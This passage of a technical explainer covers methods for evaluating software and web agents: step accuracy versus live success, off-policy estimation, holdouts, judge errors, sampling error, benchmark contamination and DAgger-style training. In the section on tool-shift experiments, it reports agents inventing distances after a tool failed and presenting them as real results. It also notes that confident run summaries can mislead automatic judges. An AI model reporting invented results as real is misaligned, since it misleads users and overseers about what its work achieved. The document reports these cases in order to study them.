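The theorem is more useful for explaining why scores can mislead. Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, which could be a choice between the recorded sneakers, an equally suitable pair and a boot. One model chooses these with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The second model has twice the step accuracy because it chooses the recorded sneakers twice as often, but it chooses a suitable pair only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the first.

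### Training data and the KL penalty in GUI-Libra

Yang and colleagues started with 170,000 steps from public recordings and filtered out likely errors. They had an 8-billion-parameter model predict each action ten times and dropped steps where less than 30% of the predictions matched the recording. A larger model then checked that each recorded click fell on the intended element. The filters left 81,000 steps, about 85% of them from phones. Dropping steps with few matching predictions removes wrong labels, but it probably also removes hard steps and steps with several good answers.

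For reinforcement learning, the researchers cut the data to 40,000 steps by removing many phone recordings and many early steps, which are repetitive because many runs begin on the same home screen. This balancing raised a 3-billion-parameter model's step accuracy on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, by only 0.5 points, or by 3.7 points if a match in any of four attempts counted. The same imbalance can distort a test, because many easy opening steps raise the average score. Wrong labels also distort test results. Yang and colleagues found errors in about 20% of AndroidControl's steps and kept 398 of 500 examples in their cleaned test set.

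The first stage was supervised training on a mix of examples with and without written reasoning, with extra weight on the tokens for actions and click positions. GRPO then rewarded the model mainly for matching the recorded action, with a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

The theoretical case for the penalty is that it limits changes in both *C* and η. If the KL divergence from the supervised model is at most ε in every situation, then

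$$\eta \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}, \qquad C \le C_{\text{ref}} + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho}$$

where δ limits the probability that the supervised model gives to unrecorded actions, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model's own mismatch, and ρ is the frequency of the rarest situation in the log. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, η can be at most 0.2. The limit on *C* is far too loose to use. If the rarest situation makes up one ten-thousandth of the log, ten steps allow *C* to grow by 20,000. A small η does not itself improve the guarantee, either. The penalty helps comparisons between checkpoints because η varies less, so a change in step accuracy is more likely to reflect a change in correctness.

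In the experiments, runs with and without the penalty earned similar training rewards, but without it both step accuracy on AndroidControl and live success on AndroidWorld declined as training continued. The final 3-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| KL coefficient | AndroidControl step accuracy | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 21.7% |
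| 0.05 | 49.8% | 20.0% |

The live test had 115 tasks, so the best setting beat no penalty by four tasks.

Yang and colleagues also compared the two scores across intermediate checkpoints of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. The published p-values imply about 14 checkpoints in each group, too few to be sure that the penalty caused the difference. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 14 separately trained models would.

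A related experiment trained models to click on a described element, a task with one step and usually one right answer. Scores on two tests of this skill correlated at about 0.98 without any KL penalty. This fits the theory, because errors cannot accumulate over one step and there are few valid alternatives to miss.

The researchers also made GRPO penalize actions that did not match the recording less when few of the eight attempts at a step matched, because the mismatches were then more likely to include valid alternatives. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, another gain of four tasks. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, they chose a setting that adjusted the penalty in the opposite direction, so the rule does not seem to be general.

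### When step accuracy and live success disagree

Step accuracy may not be a reliable way to compare different kinds of agent, even when it correlates well with live success within one training run. On AndroidControl, GUI-Libra's 3-billion-parameter model had a step accuracy of 57.3%, and GPT-4o, paired with a separate model for locating elements, had 57.0%. On AndroidWorld, GUI-Libra's model completed 25.2% of tasks and the GPT-4o system completed 42.6%. GPT-4o may have chosen more valid actions that differed from the recorded ones, or recovered from more mistakes, though the two systems also used different scaffolds.

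Changes in training data can also raise live success without raising step accuracy, so a developer who looks only at step accuracy could miss the improvement. When Yang and colleagues added examples without written reasoning to the supervised stage, AndroidWorld success rose from 5.2% to 11.3%, while AndroidControl step accuracy stayed level (45.7% before and 45.5% after).

In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents* (2024), Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues found early evidence that how well an agent predicts logged expert runs can be a poor guide to its live success. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on successful WorkArena runs by two larger models and measured how much probability it gave to held-out expert runs. On new versions of familiar tasks, the learning rate that produced the worst predictions of the expert produced the best live agent. On unfamiliar tasks, all the learning rates led to similar predictions,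 but one produced an agent that lost almost all ability to do the tasks.

Caccia and colleagues read that agent's attempts at three checkpoints. It did best after 5,120 training examples. After 10,240, it had stopped writing out its reasoning and completed only one task, probably by luck. Whenever the task was to change the current user, it first clicked element "a324", the example action in its prompt. The researchers suggest that it failed because it had trained only on the expert's situations and had forgotten how to reason. The experiments show that an agent's live performance can collapse even as it fits the expert better, but they used one small model and two training runs per setting, so they don't show how common such failures are.

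Live scores can also be higher than offline ones. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, tested phone agents on popular Chinese apps. Their offline test had 109 tasks with an average of five steps, and a task counted as complete only if every action matched the recording:

| Model | Step accuracy | Offline task success | Live task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
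| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Five independent steps at 77.4% accuracy would all match 28% of the time, close to the offline result for UI-TARS. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to recovery, since a live agent can go back after a wrong step. Live tests also accept valid routes that differ from the recording, and the results don't show how much each effect contributed. The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 86 of the tasks ran live, because some apps had login problems, and GPT-4o judged whether they succeeded. Unlike the offline UItron models, the live ones had been through reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites a larger gap from earlier work, where an agent's success rate was 12% offline and 36% live.

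Offline task success usually underestimates live success, while step accuracy can greatly overestimate it on long tasks. How these measures relate to live success depends on how easily the agent can recover from mistakes. In OpenCUA, offline step success rose with live success when agents had a budget of 15 steps. A tight budget leaves few steps for recovery, so the first choice at each step matters more.

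Giving the model its own earlier reasoning brings the test closer to live conditions, as in the replay metric from UI-S1. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's reasoning in its history when its action matches the recording and uses the recorded step otherwise. Across six models, this version of step accuracy tracked AndroidWorld success more closely than ordinary step accuracy did. Qu and colleagues do not recommend the method as a substitute for live testing.

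### Reweighting logged runs

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a new agent's live reward from runs by a different agent. The simplest version, importance sampling, gives more weight to runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce. For *n* logged runs with rewards $R_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

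The probabilities of the environment's replies cancel, because the shop responds in the same way to both agents.

Suppose the logged agent bought the right sneakers half the time, for a reward of 1, and the wrong ones half the time, for a reward of 0. Suppose also that the new agent would choose the right pair with probability 0.75. Successful runs then get a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and the others get 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Half the runs have a weighted reward of 1.5 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.75, the new agent's true success rate.

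In a longer task, a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the same kind of choice occurs at ten steps, a run that takes the favoured action every time has a weight of 1.5^10, or about 58, and one that takes the other action every time has a weight of about 0.001. Only one logged run in 1,024 would have the weight of 58, so the estimate depends heavily on how many such runs the log happens to contain. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 1,000 ten-step runs provide about as much information as 107 runs by the new agent. At 50 steps, 1,000 logged runs provide less information than a single run by the new agent.

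Importance sampling works even less well for real language agents. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared logged and new agents on WebShop and found run weights that differed from 1 by factors of more than a trillion. Two agents may also click the same links but word their reasoning differently, which pushes the ratio far from 1. Importance sampling also needs the logged agent's probabilities, which developers often lack for a closed model, and it cannot account for actions that the logged agent would never take.

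Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards, but a single run may still determine nearly all of it. Clipping, which caps the largest weights, makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Both methods can work for short sequences of decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluated a coaching system's choice of tool and style one turn at a time, capping weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The study does not present its results as unbiased estimates of the value of whole conversations.

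### Estimating values instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying ratios by training a value function for the new agent. It moves each estimate towards the recorded reward plus the average value of the new agent's next action:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow r + \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid h')\, Q(h',a')$$

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action here, whereas evaluation uses the value of the actions the new agent would choose. The agent's estimated reward is then the average value at the start of the tasks. If the agent often chooses actions that are not in the log, this estimate relies on guesses, like the earlier one for the "Trade in" link.

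Doubly robust methods start from estimated values and use the logged rewards to correct them. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{V}(h_i) + w_i\left(r_i - \hat{Q}(h_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the average of $\hat{Q}$ over the new agent's choices. Suppose the value function rates the right sneakers at 0.8 and the wrong ones at 0.2, when the true values are 1 and 0. The first term is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The corrections are 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 for a right purchase and 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 for a wrong one, and they average 0.1. The total is 0.75, the correct answer. As *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the estimate is unbiased if either the values or the weights are accurate. Over many steps, though, the correction again contains products of ratios.

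Liu and colleagues tested these methods on WebShop, ScienceWorld, a household simulator and multi-step questions. They also built a learned simulator that predicts a numerical representation of each new page. The new agent acts on the prediction, the simulator predicts the next page and the reward, and the average over many simulated runs gives the estimate. The Spearman correlations between estimated and real rankings, over six comparisons, were:

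| Method | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Liu and colleagues gave the logged agent's probabilities to the methods that needed them. They attribute some of weighted importance sampling's high scores to accidental ties, which occurred because some numbers were too small for the computer to represent.

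The simulator's result is promising, but the test was fairly easy. Most comparisons ranked one agent against versions of itself that took random actions 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, whereas neighbouring checkpoints usually differ much less. The uncertainty was also large because there were only five agents to rank; the 95% interval for the WebShop correlation ran from 0.11 to 1.00. The simulator steers its predicted pages towards ones that suit the new agent's likely actions, although a real shop's next page depends only on the history and the latest action. Removing the steering lowered the WebShop correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run, so it helped the ranking. However, steering may distort the estimated success rates, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

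*OTROPE* (2026) compares logged and new responses without using their probabilities. For long agent tasks, no current off-policy method has enough evidence behind it to replace a live test.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Logged data can still reduce the number of live tests. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Set aside complete tasks, and complete sites or apps if the agent will have to work on new ones. Correct wrong labels and limit repetitive opening steps. Keep a separate set of live tasks for the final check.
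2. Score the checkpoints with the prompts, reasoning and scaffold they will use live. Accept known alternative actions, and let each model keep its own history during replay.
3. Treat small differences as ties. At 60% accuracy on 398 independent steps, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and steps from the same run are not fully independent.
4. Read some of the outputs. A checkpoint that has stopped reasoning or keeps copying an example from its prompt may still have a good score.
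5. Shortlist several checkpoints, including an early one, since the best live agent may come before the best fit to the log. Off-policy estimates can help with the shortlist if the decisions are short and the logged agent's probabilities are available.
6. Run the shortlist on the same live tasks in a safe copy of the environment, and choose by task success. Liu and colleagues suggest spending a small live budget on the highest-ranked agents and those that are hardest to tell apart.
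7. Test the winner once on the reserved live tasks, because the score that won the selection is probably too high.

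## Testing the agent live in unfamiliar environments

Before a live test, developers need to decide what should be new to the agent. They can test new requests in the shop from the log, but to show that the agent can handle new shops, they need shops that supplied no training data. Zhang and colleagues define a new task as one that changes the goal, the constraints or the starting conditions, and a new environment as one that changes the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it receives. By this definition, even ten thousand new shopping lists for the same shop would only add tasks.

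### Holding out whole sites

Suppose developers have access to 40 shops. To test transfer to new ones, they should set aside whole shops, perhaps eight, before they record or generate any training data. If they set aside a fifth of the tasks at random instead, the agent could practise on every test shop's search page and checkout. They should also keep near-copies on the same side of the split, because two shops built from one commercial template may have identical checkouts, and a fork of a code repository shares most of its files with the original. To test the agent on new tools, they should hold out the complete tool set, including its documentation.

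A low score on the new shops may only mean that they are harder, so other tests are needed for comparison. If the agent fails in a live test on the familiar shops, the cause cannot be an unfamiliar site, so the failures point to covariate shift or to tasks beyond the model. Running the untrained model on both groups of shops shows how much harder the new ones are without the training. People should also attempt the tasks, in case some are impossible. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public.

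Four widely used benchmarks hold out different things:

| Benchmark | Live test | What it holds out | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks on self-hosted websites | The tasks | The sites, if the log includes them |
| AndroidWorld | 116 tasks in 20 phone apps | Details such as names and dates, which vary between runs | The apps and types of task |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites | The tasks and the sites' current content | The sites, and similar tasks in the original Mind2Web |
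| SWE-bench Verified | 500 issues from 12 Python repositories | The tests and the human fix | The repositories, and possibly the fix itself |

How unfamiliar an environment is depends on which trajectories the agent trained on. Lù and Reddy's student model trained on trajectories from WebArena's sites, but those sites were new to the models that Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues trained on AgentTrek.

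Live websites change between runs. A product sells out, a date in the task passes, or a shop tries a new layout on half its visitors. Some sites start blocking automated visitors. An agent's score can therefore fall from one week to the next even though the agent hasn't changed. Developers can reduce the problem by checking that each task is still possible and alternating between the agents they want to compare. They can also include an older, unchanged agent in every round. If its score drops too, the websites are the more likely cause.

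### Fixing the scaffold and resetting the environment

The scaffold, including the prompts, tools and limits on steps and tokens, should stay the same throughout a comparison. The research group Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its tests on February 12, 2026. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI retested key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

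The effect can be much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.33% on the public games in ARC Prize's test. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95.35% without changing the model's weights. In their scaffold, the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Second attempts may account for some of the gain, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better score.

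Each attempt should start from the same state, because if one run buys the last pair of sneakers, the next run cannot. On a self-hosted shopping site, developers can restore the database and the browser before every attempt. They also have to keep the agent from finding the answers. Epoch AI runs each software task in a container without network access and deletes all repository history after the date of the original issue, because that history contains the human fix.

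### Checking the automatic judge

Automatic grading can reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified grades a solution by running tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one of these, the agent must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the task description did not include.

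People may also reject work that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of three of the repositories to review patches from five models, along with the original human fixes. The study covers 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. Their review is stricter than the tests, though, because a maintainer may object to the style of a patch that fixes the bug.

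For web tasks, the judge is often another language model, whose errors can raise or lower the score. If *q* is the agent's true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, then the expected score and the corrected rate are

$$\text{score} = s\,q + f\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{\text{score} - f}{s - f}$$

If the judge accepts a fraction *s* = 0.95 of successful runs and *f* = 0.10 of failed ones, an agent that truly succeeds on 30% of tasks scores 35.5%. To estimate *s* and *f*, people should grade a random sample of accepted and rejected runs without knowing which agent produced them. Each agent needs its own sample, because an agent that ends every run with a confident summary may mislead the judge more often than one that reports uncertainty.

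### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If the tasks are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 40% on 500 tasks has a margin of ±4.3 percentage points, and 17% on 100 tasks has a margin of ±7.4. These margins are approximate for small tests. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for them, runs from 10.9% to 25.5% for the 17% score. One-point differences on small holdouts are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. For instance, Qwen3-8B with WEASEL scored 21.2% on 165 tasks, with a margin of ±6.2 points. Reducing the margin to one point at a 40% success rate would require about 9,200 tasks.

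Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose agent A solves 200 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 220:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 180 | 20 |
| **A fails** | 40 | 260 |

On two separate sets of 500 tasks, a difference of 4 points would have a margin of ±6.1, so it could easily be chance. On the same tasks, only the 60 on which the agents disagree count. With *b* tasks that only B solved and *c* that only A solved, the difference and its margin are

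$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which gives 4.0 ± 3.0 points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in just over 1% of such tests. Some published comparisons look weaker than they are because they report only the two totals.

Repeat runs help because the same agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Let $p_i$ be its chance of success on task *i*. With *K* runs per task, the standard error (SE) of the average score satisfies

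$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right]$$

where the bar marks an average over tasks. Say that an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half of 100 tasks and 70% of the time on the rest. One run per task gives a margin of ±9.6 points and five runs give ±6.8. Further repeats can't reduce the margin below ±5.9, because they do not make the set of tasks any larger.

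Tasks from the same site often succeed or fail together. In the full SWE-bench set, from which SWE-bench Verified comes, 850 of the 2,294 tasks are from Django, a web framework, as Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. A model that knows Django well gains on many tasks at once. If each site supplies *m* tasks, and the results of two tasks from one site have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only

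$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 100 tasks from each of five shops are worth about 84, and the margin on a 40% score grows from ±4.3 points to ±10.5. Ten tasks from each of 50 shops are worth 345, with a margin of ±5.2. A test of new shops therefore needs many shops more than it needs many tasks in each.

### Changing one thing at a time

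Real sites differ in many ways at once, so a low score does not show which difference caused it. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv and colleagues built a simulated service in which they could introduce changes separately. It contains data on places in Beijing, with random strings in place of names and phone numbers so that a model cannot answer from memory. The agent has 12 tools for looking up places, measuring distances and calculating ticket prices. Tasks take one to six steps. To find a place's coordinates from its phone number, for example, the agent looks up the place's name and then its coordinates.

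The researchers trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct until both levelled off with the familiar tools. One learned from clean demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning. The other practised with the simulated tools using GRPO. Both then attempted 880 tasks about new places, first with the original tools and then under four kinds of shift. Query shifts changed the wording of the request, action shifts the tools, and observation shifts the tools' replies. The domain shift changed all three by turning the service into one for medical registration. The success rates were:

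| Shift | Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | New places only | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Query | Vaguer or less direct request | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Query | Irrelevant text around the request | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Action | Synonym as a tool's name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Action | Random string as a tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Action | Familiar name, new function | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
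| Action | Reversed order of dependence between tools | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| Observation | New reply format | 29.3% | 82.2% | 90.5% |
| Observation | Empty reply | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Observation | Error message naming a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Domain | Medical registration | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

For tests that changed one tool at a time, the table gives the average over three tools. Many of the 880 tasks did not need the altered tool, so the losses on the tasks that did must be larger than the averages shown.

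The fine-tuned agent seems to have relied heavily on familiar names. It lost 32.5 points when a tool kept its name but its documentation described a different function. It also tended to ignore replies that should have changed its plan. In one test, the distance tool returned an error saying it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The GRPO agent repeated the call with mode 3, but the fine-tuned agent invented an explanation of the new mode and looked up an unrelated phone number.

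Live practice did not make the GRPO agent more robust to every change. When irrelevant text surrounded the request, its score fell by 30.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the fine-tuned agent. Both agents lost more than 40 points when tools depended on each other in the reverse of the order they had learned. The four-point gap between the agents on that test is within the ±4.6 points expected from two separate samples, so telling them apart would require a paired comparison.

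Fine-tuning raised success by 53.0 points in the original service and 32.4 points in the medical one, so about 61% of the gain carried over. For GRPO, 98% of the gain carried over. But the medical service was a fairly easy test, because each of its 12 tools corresponded to one of the originals and the steps for solving a task stayed the same. A new website with a different sequence of steps could be much harder.

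Between training steps 40 and 280, the GRPO agent's success rate rose from 49.9% to 68.2% on the test in which the distance tool's familiar name became misleading. Its score on the unchanged tools rose faster, so the share of its normal accuracy that it kept on the altered test fell from 92% to 75%. Lv and colleagues describe robustness as declining with further training, but for the GRPO agent this is true only of the relative measure. The fine-tuned agent's success rate on the altered test also rose slightly between steps 400 and 800.

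The fine-tuned agent and the GRPO agent were both bad at giving up on tasks they could not complete. When the only tool for a task failed permanently, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the fine-tuned agent 0.2%. In one such case, the fine-tuned agent reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had worked. In another run, the GRPO agent acknowledged the failure but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. The GRPO agent had no incentive to refuse, because its reward had counted only correct answers and formatting, and every training task had an answer.

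The researchers' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, adds disturbances to the demonstrations. By default, 30% of the training data consists of altered trajectories of three types:

1. A tool returns an unexpected message, such as a request to use another tool, and the agent corrects its call.
2. A tool fails permanently, and the agent declines to answer.
3. The names and documentation of tools change, while their functions stay the same.

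The results after 800 training steps were as follows, where the first two rows show the share of normal accuracy that the agent lost:

| Test | Clean demonstrations | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, new function | 50.4% lost | 4.1% lost |
| Message naming a replacement tool | 45.3% lost | 5.3% lost |
| Refusal when the only tool fails | 0.2% refused | 99.6% refused |

The agent still answered most of the altered tasks correctly, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. In a third test, the remedy reduced the loss from 28.0% to 9.8%. Lv and colleagues label this the test with reversed dependencies, but its results without the remedy match those for the medical service, so the remedy's effect on reversed dependencies is unclear.

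Each type of disturbance fixed a different problem. When trained with unexpected messages alone, the agent lost only 3.2% of its accuracy when redirected to a replacement tool, but it refused just 1.7% of impossible tasks. When trained with permanent failures alone, it refused 99.2% of impossible tasks but still lost 36.5% of its accuracy under redirection. These improvements suggest that the fine-tuned agent's problems came largely from its clean training data rather than from imitation itself. They are weaker evidence that the agent could handle surprises its developers have not thought of, because the training disturbances were similar in kind to those in the tests, though not identical in form.

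Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese map provider, and retrained both agents. The trends were similar, so the main comparison does not depend entirely on simulated tools.

### The standing of SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of faulty tests, and recommended that other developers do the same. The 82 tasks with serious problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19.1% unsolved. Further progress would therefore have depended heavily on tasks whose tests might reject correct work.

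The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to test what they remembered, and all three reproduced the human fix or exact details for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. While working on a Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later Django version. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the task description did not mention it.

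Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. SWE-bench Verified can still help compare a small model before and after training on logs, because both versions had the same earlier exposure to public code. But the training might improve the model's use of memorized code, so new private repositories would provide stronger evidence.

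ARC-AGI-3 has gone from nearly unsolved to largely solved in less than a year. The best verified score on its semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in early July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

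Scores from different scaffolds should be kept apart. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize gives Astra's results for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
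|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to November 20, lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the other two scores probably also come from the adapter and can't be compared with scores from the standard scaffold.

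Skill at fixed puzzles seems to be a poor guide to skill at interactive games. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. Differences in scaffold may explain some of this gap.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that frontier models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them, but not which part of training produced this ability, because successive models can differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and size all at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize attributing Opus 5's strong performance to better logical reasoning, but this doesn't explain which part of training improved that reasoning. To find out, researchers would have to train several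 versions of one model and vary a single stage, much as Lv and colleagues did with a far smaller model. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, whereas a real shop can run out of the sneakers while the agent is still comparing them.

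## Correcting the agent in situations it creates itself

A log of expert runs gives a student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. One remedy is to let the student act and have a teacher choose the next action in the situations the student reaches. If the shopping agent opens the rain boot's page by mistake, the teacher might go back to the search results. The student then trains to predict the teacher's action from its own history, including the wrong click.

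### Labels, handovers and scores

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, works in rounds:

1. The student learns a first policy by cloning the teacher's recordings.
2. Student and teacher share control of new live runs. At each step, the teacher acts with probability β and the student with probability 1 − β.
3. The teacher gives its own action for every situation in these runs, including those in which the student acted.
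4. The student trains on all the situations and teacher actions collected so far.
5. The next round uses a lower β, so the student controls more of each run.

The environment may therefore carry out the student's action while the student learns the teacher's. On the results page, the shop opens the boot that the student clicked, but the training label is the teacher's click on the sneakers.

Lauffer and colleagues point out two difficulties for language agents when a teacher suggests alternative actions but the student's own actions are the ones carried out. The student never carries out the teacher's alternative, so no test can show whether it would have led to success. The labels also don't form a continuous run, because each history continues with the student's action, which makes generating the labels and training on them less efficient.

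They therefore use a variant in which the student starts the task and the teacher finishes it:

1. The developer draws a random switch point.
2. The student acts alone until then.
3. The teacher takes over with the student's history and works until the task ends.
4. If the run succeeds, the student trains on the teacher's part.

An earlier algorithm, AggreVaTe, used the same kind of handover from student to teacher. The complete run has an outcome, so developers can filter it like any other log. But after the switch, the student has less and less influence on which situations come up, because the teacher soon brings the run back to familiar ones.

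In on-policy distillation, the student completes the whole run and the teacher only scores its text. *TurnOPD* (2026) sets out the multi-turn version, in which a frozen teacher supervises each token in the context that the student has produced. For a token *y* in context *c*, the sampled form of the method uses the score

$$w = \log \pi_T(y \mid c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student wrote "boot" with a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have written it with a probability of 0.01, the score is −3.40, and training makes the word less likely there. A token with a probability of 0.6 from the student and 0.9 from the teacher scores +0.41 and becomes more likely. On average, these updates reduce the KL divergence of the student from the teacher in the student's own situations. The sampled form has a weakness, though. The teacher never writes out a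 better action, so the student has to produce one itself before the score can reinforce it.

| Method | Whose situations | Whose actions the student trains on | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The teacher's | The teacher's | Recorded runs |
| DAgger | A mixture, with a growing share from the student | The teacher's | A new answer in every situation |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | The student's, then the teacher's | The teacher's | Control of live runs after the switch |
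| On-policy distillation | The student's | The student's own, with scores from the teacher | Token probabilities for the student's text |

The last requirement rules out most closed models, whose owners do not provide these probabilities. A teacher from another model family may also split text into different tokens, which complicates the comparison. DAgger and the handover need only the teacher's written output.

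### Handing over a software repair

Lauffer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, as the teacher. Their main student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, which they had first trained on 2,000 of Claude's recorded runs.

They also measured how student and teacher diverge, using two open models trained by cloning Claude. Each model made 50 runs on ten randomly chosen repair tasks. An embedding model converted the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers compared student and teacher by Fréchet distance, which grows as the averages or spreads of two sets of points become more different. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Different samples of Claude's own runs stayed close throughout.

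The trend is more trustworthy than the exact distances, because each comparison fitted a 4,096-dimensional distribution to only ten runs. Long runs are also a selected group, since the easier attempts have already ended by turn 30. A large distance does not necessarily mean an error, because a student may look for a bug in a different but sensible order.

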